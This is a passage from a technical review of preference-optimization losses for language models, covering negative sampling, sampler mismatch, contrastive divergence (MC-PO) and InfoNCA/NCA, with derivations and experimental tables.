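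| DPO, one negative | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.082 |
| S-DPO, several negatives | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.093 |
| Mult-DPO, several of each | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.110 |

S-DPO, which trains with several negatives, scored higher than DPO on all three datasets and almost doubled its score on Goodreads. But it did no better than supervised fine-tuning on any of them. Only training with several positives beat supervised fine-tuning, and it did so on every dataset except MovieLens-10M.

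Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using more or harder negatives. Their loss is an upper bound on an exact ranking loss that takes too much computation to use, and the bound becomes tighter as the negatives' total weight grows. With one positive, the two losses are equal, so this reason does not apply. Their experiments varied the kind of negatives but not the number. At the start of each epoch, they redrew the negatives from the catalogue, favouring items the current policy scored highly, and accuracy improved. Of all the recommendation experiments, this one comes closest to sampling negatives from the policy itself.

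### Images as negatives

In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models that answer questions about images. Their method, MISP-DPO, keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. The positive is the image the answer describes, and the negatives come from COCO, a public collection of photographs. Performance on three benchmarks peaked at three negatives. With five, performance fell on HallusionBench, a test of whether models describe things that are not in the image.

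Li and colleagues suggest that the additional images were redundant or of low quality. This is likely, because their procedure picks images one at a time, scoring each by how informative it is, with a bonus for differing from those already chosen. The fourth and fifth picks are therefore usually weaker than the first three. Adding negatives this way also changes their distribution, which changes the optimum, so the peak at three doesn't measure the effect of $K$ alone.

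The choice of images mattered more than their number. The table gives the average improvement over the untrained model across the benchmarks.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on text only | 21.1% | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| Three random images | 22.2% | −0.4% | 8.6% |
| Three selected images | 30.1% | 5.4% | 19.9% |

Two of the three models did worse when trained with three random images as negatives than when trained with DPO and no image negatives. A random image is usually so different from the correct one that the comparison is trivial, as we would expect from the density-chasm argument.

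### Several responses from the policy

*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of responses sampled from the model being trained. Its loss, MPO, divides the responses to a prompt into a preferred set and a rejected set, and raises the preferred set's share of the total $\sum e^{f}$. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved steadily on AlpacaEval 2 as the number of responses per prompt rose from two to eight. A reward model sorted the responses, so these are comparison labels. A larger group adds preferred responses as well as rejected ones.

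A separate experiment with existing UltraFeedback responses helps distinguish the two, because it includes a version with one preferred response and several rejected ones. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| One preferred, several rejected | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| Several preferred, several rejected | 18.4 | 18.4 |

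Adding only rejected responses made one model worse and barely improved the other. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, both models scored 2.6 points lower than with DPO. The improvement came when preferred responses were added too.

Gupta and colleagues also state in their abstract that "alignment bias" falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of responses per prompt, but in the theorem behind this claim, $n$ counts only the preferred responses. Alignment bias is the difference between the average characteristics (such as helpfulness) that the model learns from those $n$ responses and the averages over all acceptable responses. The theorem assumes that the responses are independent samples, that their characteristics have bounded variance, and that the model has enough capacity.

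Under these assumptions, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is the rate at which the average of $n$ independent draws approaches the true mean. The same rate would apply to supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses, so it is not a reason to add negatives.

The method's data also violate the assumption that the preferred responses are independent samples from the acceptable ones, because a reward model selects them from the policy's output. If acceptable responses average 200 words but the selected ones average 300, collecting more selected responses makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centred on 300.

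## When the sampler is not the one the loss assumes

With source labels, the score learns a ratio with the negative sampler $q$ in the denominator. Developers who draw negatives from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at $\beta=1$ rely on $q$ cancelling with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which leaves $p^+$ as the target. The two cancel only if the negatives follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ exactly, and often they don't. The negatives may come from sampling at a lower temperature, from an older checkpoint, or from a different model.

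Suppose a developer means to sample from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but actually samples from $q$. Dividing the actual target by the intended one gives, up to a normalizing constant,

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p^+/q)^{1/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\beta}}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference gives a response 5% more probability than the sampler does, the response gains a factor of 1.05 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is $1.05^{10}\approx1.6$, and at $\beta=0.01$ it is about 130. Errors also compound over the length of a response, so an error of 0.1% per word comes to 22% over 200 words, which becomes a factor of about 7 at $\beta=0.1$.

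### Three mismatched samplers

The table uses the two-answer case in which the reference and the positives both have odds of 4 to 1. With negatives drawn from the reference, the policy would have nothing to learn, so any change in it comes from the mismatch between the sampler used and the one the loss assumes.

| Negatives actually come from | Their odds of A to B | Target odds, β = 1 | Target odds, β = 0.1 |
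|---|---|---|---|
| the reference, as intended | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| the reference at temperature 0.8 | 5.7 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| an older policy with even odds | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 | about 4 million to 1 |
| the reference raised to the power 3/4 | 2.8 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 | 128 to 1 |

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how predictable generated text is. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the probability of each possible next word to the power $1/T$ and renormalizes. At 0.8 the power is 1.25, which makes likely words even more likely. Answer A is then more common among the negatives than among the positives, so under the loss it counts as evidence that a response was rejected. At $\beta=0.1$ this effect reverses the policy's preference.

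In longer text, the same effect occurs at every word. Suppose the reference chooses between two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Sampling at temperature 0.8 raises the odds of the more common word from 9 to about 15.6, and the mismatch factor favours an answer with the rarer word by a factor of $9^{0.25}\approx1.7$ at $\beta=1$ and 243 at $\beta=0.1$. Training on low-temperature negatives therefore makes the policy's own distribution flatter. If developers keep updating both the sampler and the reference, the fixed point becomes the policy whose samples at temperature 0.8 match the positives. That may be what they want if the model will also be sampled at 0.8 for users.

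Negatives sampled from an old checkpoint do no harm if that checkpoint is also the reference, as in a single round of SPIN. If developers update the reference but keep the old negatives, the two no longer match, and the factor becomes $(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{old}})^{1/\beta}$, which repeats the last update raised to the power $1/\beta$. In the table, an earlier round has already moved the policy from even odds to 4 to 1. The old negatives multiply those odds by another 4 at $\beta=1$ and by $4^{10}$ at $\beta=0.1$.

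The last row borrows word2vec's sampler, which draws context words in proportion to $P(c)^{3/4}$. This is the same as sampling word frequencies at temperature 4/3, so it errs in the opposite direction from a temperature of 0.8. Word2vec's scores are free dot products with no $\beta$ and no reference, and they converge to

$$f(w,c)=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)+\tfrac14\log P(c)-\log K+\text{constant}.$$

If two context words have equal PMI but one is 10,000 times as common, its score is higher by $\frac14\log 10{,}000\approx2.3$. Converting these scores back into probabilities requires multiplying $e^{f}$ by $P(c)^{3/4}$ rather than by $P(c)$.

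None of this applies to comparison labels from a Bradley–Terry judge, for which the sampler drops out of the target.

### Subtracting log q

The remedy is to put the true sampler into the loss. Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024), in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence*, write the softmax loss with each candidate weighted by its model probability divided by its sampling probability. For a policy this means using the score $\log\pi(y)-\log q(y)$. At the optimum,

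$$\log\pi(y)-\log q(y)=\log p^+(y)-\log q(y)+c,$$

so $\pi=p^+$ for every sampler that covers the responses. This version has no reference and no $\beta$. To keep both, we can add the log of the mismatch to the usual score:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The target is then the intended one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\beta}$. With this score, all three mismatched samplers in the table give 4 to 1 at any $\beta$.

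The second term must stay outside the factor $\beta$. Using $\beta(\log\pi-\log q)$ instead makes $q$ the reference and changes the target to $q\,(p^+/q)^{1/\beta}$, which is about a million to 1 with the stale negatives and $\beta=0.1$. For the binary loss, the classifier must also subtract $\log K$, as in the general formula in *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen, 2023).

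The correction needs $\log q$ for every candidate, including the positive. Computing it takes one more pass through a model if the sampler is an old checkpoint or uses a known temperature, but nobody outside the companies can compute it for responses from a mixture of commercial models. The correction also doesn't make a poor sampler efficient. If $\pi/q$ grows by 5% per word, a 200-word response gets about 17,000 times the weight of one whose ratio is 1, so a single candidate can outweigh all the others.

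The correction also can't help where $q$ is zero, as when the software discards unlikely words. If each word of a human-written answer has a 98% chance of being kept, only about 2% of 200-word answers have no discarded words. For the rest, the uncorrected loss has no finite optimum. In the corrected loss, their weight $\pi/q$ is infinite, so the classifier already assigns them probability 1 of being positives and they contribute no gradient.

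One fix is to generate a tenth of the negatives without the cut. The ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/q$ then never exceeds 10, as long as the correction uses the density of the whole mixture as $q$. Olmin and colleagues require the sampler to cover everything the model can produce, not only the positives, because any probability the model puts on outputs the sampler never draws doesn't affect the loss.

### Rejected responses as estimates of a normalizer

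So far the mismatch has been an accident. Some methods choose negatives that differ from the reference's samples on purpose, and the argument for doing so comes from maximum likelihood. With many negatives, the softmax loss fits the distribution $m(y)\propto q(y)\,e^{f(y)}$ to the positives. The likelihood gradient for one positive is

$$-\nabla f(y^+)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim m}[\nabla f(y)],$$

where the second term is the gradient of the log of $m$'s normalizer. Computing it exactly would require an average over every possible response.

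*Contrastive divergence*, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, approximates that average with a short random walk. The walk starts at a real data point and follows a rule, called a kernel, that would leave samples from $m$ distributed as $m$. The point it reaches after one or a few steps stands in for a sample from $m$.

Olmin and colleagues prove that the softmax loss is contrastive divergence with a single step. The step draws $K$ candidates from $q$, adds the positive, and picks one of the $K+1$ with probability proportional to $e^{f}$. The softmax gradient averages over the possible picks instead of sampling one.

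They also explain why including the positive in the sum matters. Ordinary importance sampling estimates the normalizer from the $K$ noise samples alone, and the gradient of the log of that estimate is biased. Including the positive removes the bias if the positive follows the model's distribution, which is nearly true late in training. In their experiments with 20 noise samples on a 21-dimensional dataset, the softmax loss reached a test log-likelihood of −15, and importance sampling reached −607.

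*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) applies this to language models. It treats rejected responses as the samples that estimate the normalizer. The responses that are likely under $m$ estimate it best, because the gradient requires an average over $m$. The paper's method, MC-PO, therefore weights each available rejected candidate for a prompt by $e^{f}$ under the current policy and draws the negative in proportion to these weights.

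*Hard negatives* are negatives that the model does not easily distinguish from positives. They produce larger gradients in DPO, because the gradient's weight, $\sigma(f(y^-)-f(y^+))$, increases with the negative's score. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) justifies using them in a similar way to MC-PO. The gradient from a few sampled negatives is biased relative to that of a softmax over all possible answers, and mining hard negatives is an attempt to reduce this bias. But reducing the bias during training does not guarantee that the model reaches the same solution as it would with the full softmax.

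### Picking by score halves the log-ratio

In contrastive divergence, the picked sample enters the gradient at full weight, because the picking has already favoured high scores. MC-PO passes the picked sample to the softmax loss, which weights it by $e^{f}$ a second time. With many candidates to pick from, the negatives follow

$$q'(y)\propto q(y)\,e^{f(y)}.$$

Putting $q'$ into the formula for the best score gives

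$$f(y)=\log\frac{p^+(y)}{q'(y)}+c=\log\frac{p^+(y)}{q(y)}-f(y)+c',\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(y)=\tfrac12\log\frac{p^+(y)}{q(y)}+\tfrac{c'}{2}.$$

The fitted log-ratio is half what random negatives would give, and the target is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(p^+/q)^{1/(2\beta)}$, as if the developer had doubled $\beta$. In the main two-answer example, where the reference and the sampler each give both answers equal probability, the odds become 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1 at $\beta=1$, and about 1,000 to 1 instead of a million to 1 at $\beta=0.1$.

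We can check the first of these numbers from the data. At odds of 2 to 1 with $\beta=1$, the kernel picks A as the negative two thirds of the time. A beats B in 0.8 × 1/3 = 27% of pairs and B beats A in 0.2 × 2/3 = 13%, so the pairs also favour A by 2 to 1 and the policy does not change. Here $q'$ is the policy, so this is the fixed point for policy-sampled negatives with a fixed reference.

With only five candidates, the odds are already 2.2 to 1. The algorithm as printed also allows the kernel to pick the positive itself, and then the halving is exact for any number of candidates.

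With comparison labels, the target does not depend on the sampler when the candidates are fixed before the judge chooses and nothing afterwards depends on the scores. MC-PO violates the second condition by using scores to pick the loser after the winner is known, which over-represents pairs in which the higher-scoring response lost. With a Bradley–Terry judge and many candidates, the optimal score is $r/2$ instead of $r$.

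If the kernel picks negatives with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma f}$, the same algebra gives the log-ratio divided by $1+\gamma$. Random negatives have $\gamma=0$ and MC-PO has $\gamma=1$. Always taking the highest-scoring candidate corresponds to a very large $\gamma$, which flattens the scores and keeps the policy close to the reference. At $\gamma=-1$, which favours easy negatives, the equation has no solution unless $p^+=q$, so the scores grow without limit.

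Developers can keep the hard negatives and the original target by applying the log $q$ correction with $q'$ as the sampler. This subtracts a frozen copy of $f$ from every score, so all $K+1$ candidates have equal weight at each step. The expected gradient is then $K/(K+1)$ times the likelihood gradient for $m$, so the correction turns MC-PO back into contrastive divergence.

### MC-PO in experiments

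The MC-PO experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of them, which had previously had only supervised fine-tuning, were trained on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from models such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The top response was the positive, and the negative came from the bottom five. The second response was left out to reduce noise in the pairs. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was trained on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Six were sampled per prompt, two each at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and a 70-billion-parameter model selected the positive.

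The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, averaged over three training runs. OnMC-PO is a version that splits training into three segments and generates new responses from the current checkpoint at the start of each.

| | Mistral-7B, Nectar | Llama-3.1-8B, Nectar | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random negative | 25.07 / 42.01 | 33.74 / 60.25 | 64.22 / 75.88 |
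| MC-PO | 30.86 / 52.75 | 35.84 / 63.77 | 66.90 / 76.71 |
| OnMC-PO | 30.52 / 52.90 | 39.70 / 64.21 | 72.63 / 77.71 |

MC-PO beat DPO and nine other preference methods in five of the six comparisons. The largest gains, on Mistral, are the least certain, because DPO's results there had standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points between runs. The gains on the third model were smaller, which the researchers attribute to how similar its six responses were.

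A further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B varied the number of negatives.

| | 1 negative | 2 negatives | 3 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, random | 33.74 | 33.73 | 34.36 |
| AlpacaEval 2, kernel | 35.84 | 36.73 | 37.40 |
| Arena-Hard, random | 60.25 | 61.53 | 61.16 |
| Arena-Hard, kernel | 63.77 | 64.53 | 66.16 |

Using more random negatives improved results very little, while using more negatives picked by the kernel improved them by about two points. The number of negatives doesn't change the target, so the difference must come from how training approaches it. Repeating DPO on each positive paired with every candidate took four times as long and scored only 34.18 and 59.62. The kernel adds about 30% to the training time.

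It is difficult to say how much of the advantage comes from harder negatives. Picking by score acts like a larger $\beta$, and every method with a $\beta$ used 0.01. The experiments lack a run of DPO with random negatives at $\beta=0.02$, which would help separate the two effects. The kernel is also weaker than its description suggests. All scores are zero at the start of training, so it begins by picking at random. At $\beta=0.01$, two candidates whose log-ratios differ by 10 have weights that differ by a factor of only 1.1.

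Using the lowest-scoring candidate as the negative gave poor results that varied widely between runs, as the lack of an optimum at $\gamma=-1$ would suggest. Always using the highest-scoring candidate worked about as well as the kernel, even though its exact target would stay close to the reference. These models were probably still far from their exact targets after two epochs.

A test with corrupted data is also puzzling. The researchers added to each candidate set a copy of the preferred response with two tokens swapped. With this copy as the only negative, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1.08%. Choosing the negative at random from the set gave 23.62%, and using the kernel gave 28.98%. They attribute this to the kernel avoiding the garbled copy based on the candidates' log-probabilities. But the algorithm weights candidates by the policy's probability relative to the reference's,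 and garbled text can be equally unlikely under both. Even if the weights used the policy's probability alone, a copy with a log-probability 20 nats lower would lose only about a fifth of its weight at $\beta=0.01$.

The online version has its own theoretical argument. If the positive is a sample from $m$, the estimated gradient of the log-normalizer is unbiased, and the paper takes this to explain why online methods do better than offline ones. Under that assumption, however, the other half of the gradient cancels it:

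$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim m}[\nabla f(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim m}[\nabla f(y)]=0.$$

A model that uses its own samples as positives, without selecting among them, learns nothing from them on average. OnMC-PO learns because it samples several responses and uses the best as the positive. All of the training signal comes from this selection, which also violates the proposition's condition.

Online DPO, which used fresh responses and a random negative, scored 72.63 on AlpacaEval 2, the same as OnMC-PO. The improvement over MC-PO's 66.90 therefore came from the fresh responses. On Arena-Hard, choosing the negative with the kernel did seem to help, since OnMC-PO scored 77.71 and online DPO scored 73.28.

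### Which sampler has the lowest variance?

In *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) tested the common belief that the best noise is as similar to the data as possible because this makes the classification task hardest. They studied the binary loss with the $\log q$ correction, for which the target is the data distribution whatever the noise, so their result concerns only the variance of the fitted parameters.

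For a model with one parameter, write $g(y)=\nabla\log\pi(y)$ at the optimum. With many negatives, the variance added by sampling them is proportional to

$$\sum_y\frac{p^+(y)^2\,g(y)^2}{q(y)}.$$

Minimizing this over distributions $q$ gives $q(y)\propto p^+(y)\,|g(y)|$. The best noise distribution gives more probability to responses that are both common among the positives and sensitive to the parameter. Chehab and colleagues prove this both in the limit of many noise samples and when the noise is very close to the data. In the limit of very few noise samples, they conjecture that the best noise concentrates on a handful of points.

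When the unknown parameter is the variance of a bell curve, the best noise distribution has zero density one standard deviation from the centre, where a small change in the variance does not change the curve's height. If the noise must also be a bell curve and there are as many noise samples as data samples, the best noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data.

In the two-answer example, positives are A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. With the log odds as the parameter, $g$ is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The products $p^+|g|$ are both 0.16, so the best sampler draws A and B equally often. This agrees with the earlier comparison of samplers, in which several negatives drawn evenly gave a slightly lower variance than the same number drawn from the positives' distribution.

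The gain there is small, as Chehab and colleagues also found in 2023, and they add that the best noise may be hard to sample from. They also found that the common belief that the data distribution is the best noise is correct when everything about the model is known except its normalizer. For a language model, the optimal sampler would require knowing $p^+$ and the size of the gradient for every response, so it is more useful as a warning against samplers that neglect informative responses than as a recipe.

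Olmin and colleagues argue instead for noise that matches the model. As in self-contrastive estimation, the expected gradient is then proportional to the likelihood gradient, even while the model is still wrong. They tested this by fitting a five-dimensional Gaussian. Noise from the current model gave the fastest convergence, and a learned sampler that followed the model also did much better than noise from the true data distribution. The variance result is compatible with this because it describes the error that remains once the model is close to the data, when the two distributions are nearly the same.

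### Negatives that produce a chosen target

Won and colleagues keep DPO's loss uncorrected and use the mismatch to steer the policy, with rejected responses drawn from $q\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1+\beta}/(\pi^*)^{\beta}$. They assume the preferred responses come from the reference, because developers commonly fine-tune the reference on those responses first. If the rejected responses came from the same distribution, the policy would learn nothing, so the target depends entirely on how $q$ differs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

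The synthetic experiment in which DPO recovered the chosen policy thus directly tests the mismatch factor. Its target was the reference policy at temperature $\tau$. At $\beta=1$, the formula makes the negatives proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,2-1/\tau}$. For $\tau=4$ this is $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1.75}$, which is the reference sampled at a temperature of about 0.57. Training on those negatives flattened the policy, as the temperature calculation predicts.

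Developers can only use the formula to guide data collection if they already know $\pi^*$. When $\beta$ is small, they must also control the mix of negatives very precisely. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and A makes up half of both the reference policy's responses and the positives. For the policy to learn to prefer A by 4 to 1, A should make up 46.5% of the negatives. At 50% the policy would learn nothing, and at 43% it would prefer A by about 17 to 1.

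Won and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two real preference datasets, with and without the reference in the score. The version with the reference did better when judged by a separate reward model. They conclude that the preferences in these datasets describe a change from the reference rather than the desired policy. The experiment tests the form of the score, not whether the rejected responses in those datasets were well chosen.

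### Samplers that speed up online DPO

In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study how quickly gradient descent converges when a Bradley–Terry judge labels the comparisons. They focus on speed because every sampler they consider leads to the same target. They measure the largest remaining error in the difference between two scores, assuming exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate parameter for every response.

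With uniformly sampled pairs, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. A proposed mixed sampler lowers this bound to $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five steps, the bound is about 0.07 for the uniform sampler and 0.0000002 for the mixed one. An example with three responses proves that the uniform sampler can't match the mixed sampler's rate.

The reason lies in the slope of the logistic function. For a pair whose rewards differ by $d$, the gradient corrects an error at a rate proportional to $\sigma'(d)$, which shrinks as $d$ grows. Uniform sampling therefore fixes errors between very good and very bad responses more slowly than errors between similar ones, and no single learning rate suits both. Sampling each pair in proportion to

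$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(d)}=2+e^{d}+e^{-d}$$

evens out the rates. One step of the right length then removes the whole error except for a remainder proportional to its square. The constant 2 corresponds to uniform pairs. The other two terms correspond to pairs with one response drawn in proportion to $e^{r}$ and the other in proportion to $e^{-r}$. Since the true reward is unknown, the practical sampler uses the policy's own score in its place. With noisy gradients the error stops shrinking at a level set by the noise.

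Shi and colleagues adapted the idea to language models by mixing the word-by-word predictions of the policy and the reference. They trained on two datasets for three rounds. The table gives the final win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
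| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from sampling the current policy. The mixed sampler added another 2.4 points on the first dataset and 0.9 on the second, where the standard deviation between runs was 1.7. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the final responses, so the results measure how well each method fitted that model. They are suitable for studying optimization speed but are weaker evidence of quality as people would judge it.

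*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues mainly that frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient and speed up learning. It adds that responses the sampler cannot produce limit which solutions DPO can reach.

If the judge does not follow a single reward, the choice of sampler also affects the target. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* finds that tilting the sampler further toward the responses it already favours concentrates the DPO solution, while moving the sampler toward uniform spreads the solution's probability out. With source labels, Shi and colleagues' tilted samplers would move the target even further, by the full mismatch factor, unless the loss subtracted $\log q$.

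## Where trained models depart from the ideal target

Even with the right sampler, a trained model may not reach the target distribution, because it learns from limited data and each parameter update affects many responses. DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones.

### Responses outside the data

The softmax loss depends only on differences between the scores of sampled responses. Suppose C, the third answer from earlier, which has a probability of 0.001 under the reference, now never appears in the data. With source labels, the even sampler and $\beta=1$, every policy with odds of 4 to 1 between A and B minimizes the DPO loss, however often it answers C.

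| Policy's probabilities of A, B, C | DPO loss | Binary loss, one negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.60 | 2.33 |

In the last two rows, A and B are both less likely than under the reference. The binary loss penalizes this because it compares each score with zero.

Which of these policies training reaches depends on how the model's parameters connect the answers. If training could change each answer's weight separately, DPO would raise A's, lower B's and leave C's alone, so C would stay rare. Suppose instead that training can change only how readily the model uses a certain phrase, which appears twice in B, once in A and not at all in C. Making the phrase less likely then divides A's weight by some factor and B's by the square of that factor, so the odds of A to B rise by the same factor. At $\beta=0.1$ the target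 requires a factor of about a million. This lowers A's weight from 0.5 to about 0.0000005, far below C's 0.001. After normalization, the policy answers C 99.95% of the time, even though it minimizes the DPO loss.

Preferred and rejected responses often share much of their wording, so a training step that lowers the probability of a rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one, even in a model with billions of parameters.

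### InfoNCA and NCA

In *Noise Contrastive Alignment*, Chen and colleagues compare a softmax loss, InfoNCA, with a binary loss, NCA, partly to address this problem. Both start from an explicit reward $r$, such as a rating out of ten, and the ideal policy $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha}$. If one response came from $\pi^*$ and the others from the reference policy, the density ratio between the two policies would be $e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the reference policy's responses.

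Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly. Chen and colleagues therefore take all $K+1$ candidates from the reference and divide the "positive" label among them:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

These shares are called soft labels. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=0}^{K}w_i\log\frac{e^{f(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x,y_j)}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=0}^{K}\left[w_i\log\sigma\big(f(x,y_i)\big)+\frac{1}{K+1}\log\sigma\big(-f(x,y_i)\big)\right].$$

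Chen and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and capacity, the best score is $r/\alpha+c(x)$ for InfoNCA and $r/\alpha-\log Z(x)$ for NCA, so both have $\pi^*$ as their target. Because the implemented score includes $\beta$, InfoNCA's actual temperature is $\alpha\beta$, which is 0.0001 by default.

For NCA, the theorem also assumes the exact value of $Z(x)$, but the soft labels estimate it from a handful of candidates, which changes the target. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by $\log 4$, the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and $\alpha=\beta=1$. InfoNCA's target odds of A to B are 4 to 1 for any number of candidates, because the soft labels are correct within each set of candidates. NCA's target odds are only 1.9 to 1 with two candidates and 2.8 to 1 with four. With two candidates, the odds of A to B among the preferred responses are also 1.9 to 1, so NCA has the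 same target as supervised fine-tuning on those responses.

For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated by GPT-4. GPT-4 also scored the two benchmarks in the table, while people judged the direct comparisons with DPO.

| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Win rate against DPO |
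|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO, best response against one other | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response against each other | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

Using three negatives instead of one raised InfoNCA's MT-bench score from 7.38 to 7.63 and NCA's from 7.32 to 7.52. Chen and colleagues attribute these gains to the reward information and the extra responses. The extra responses are the more likely cause, because the soft labels are almost hard at the default $\alpha$ of 0.01. If the ratings enter the loss on their original scale, a response rated half a point higher than another gets $e^{50}$ times as much weight.

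They also argue that DPO on all the pairs did worse because it isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal policy. But when a judge's choices follow a reward, that version of DPO has the same optimum as the softmax loss, so the difference in results must have arisen during training.

NCA's clearest advantage came on reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained two models on pairs that included UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 24.5 to 35.7 with NCA and to 25.5 with DPO. For the larger Mixtral 8×7B, NCA raised the average from 56.3 to 57.9, while DPO lowered it to 50.1.

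Only the larger model had already received supervised fine-tuning on UltraInteract's preferred responses. NCA's target is close to that of supervised fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning might have given the smaller model much of the same gain. On the larger model, NCA's main benefit was avoiding the damage that DPO did.

The advantage did not hold in the later MC-PO experiments on chat responses, where NCA performed worse than DPO. This fits Chen and colleagues' own advice to use NCA for mathematics and coding, where the preferred response is often the correct answer, and DPO for general instructions.

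### Why preferred responses lose probability

Chen and colleagues attribute the falling probability of preferred responses to losses that compare only relative scores. If both responses in a pair have become less likely and have scores of −5, DPO still pushes the preferred one up and the rejected one down with weight 1/2, as it did when both scores were zero. NCA pushes the preferred one up with a net weight of 0.99 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.003, so it pulls the preferred response back toward its original probability.

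Their measurements are consistent with this account. The likelihood of preferred responses fell under DPO and InfoNCA and rose under NCA. The binary loss in SPACE had a similar effect. However, NCA with few candidates also has a less extreme target, so these experiments don't show that the relative comparison is the cause.

The ideal target can itself lower the probability of many preferred responses, as it does for SPIN at $\beta=0.1$. If the data covered every possible response, normalization would ensure that the highest-reward response did not lose probability. But the best of four sampled responses may be mediocre compared with everything the model could write, so the target may lower its probability too.

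Won and colleagues offer a different explanation based on *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. They divide the policy's probability of each response by the reference's and rescale these ratios to sum to one. For DPO's ideal target, the result is proportional to $(p^+/q)^{1/\beta}$. They argue that if this distribution has higher entropy than the reference, training spreads the policy's probability more widely. Preferred responses then lose probability because they tend to be already likely under the reference.

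To test this, Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on two instruction datasets with four values of $\beta$. On UltraFeedback, they estimated the ratio distribution's entropy at 464 to 696 nats, compared with 375 for the reference. On Magpie-Pro, they estimated it at 694 to 882 nats, compared with 418 for the reference. The probability of preferred responses fell on both datasets.

However, the rescaled ratios can have high entropy even when the policy has become more concentrated. Suppose the reference gives A and B probabilities of (0.8, 0.2), and training changes them to (0.9, 0.1). The policy is now more concentrated, but the rescaled ratios are about (0.69, 0.31), with an entropy of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the reference. Any small update leaves the ratios nearly equal, so their entropy is high whichever direction the policy moved. Won and colleagues support their claim with a qualitative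 argument rather than a proof.

The same paper introduces DPO-PG, a variant of DPO that raises the likelihood of preferred responses without raising that of rejected ones. On Arena-Hard, DPO-PG scored 24.0% after training on one dataset, compared with 25.4% to 30.0% for DPO at different values of $\beta$. On Magpie-Pro it scored 19.6%, within DPO's range of 18.5% to 23.4%. It did better than DPO on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses therefore need not harm chat performance, though it may matter more when the preferred response is the correct answer.

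These results don't establish entropy as the cause. Among the DPO runs on the first dataset, the one with the highest estimated entropy, 651 nats, had the lowest Arena-Hard score.

### Separating the two halves of the gradient

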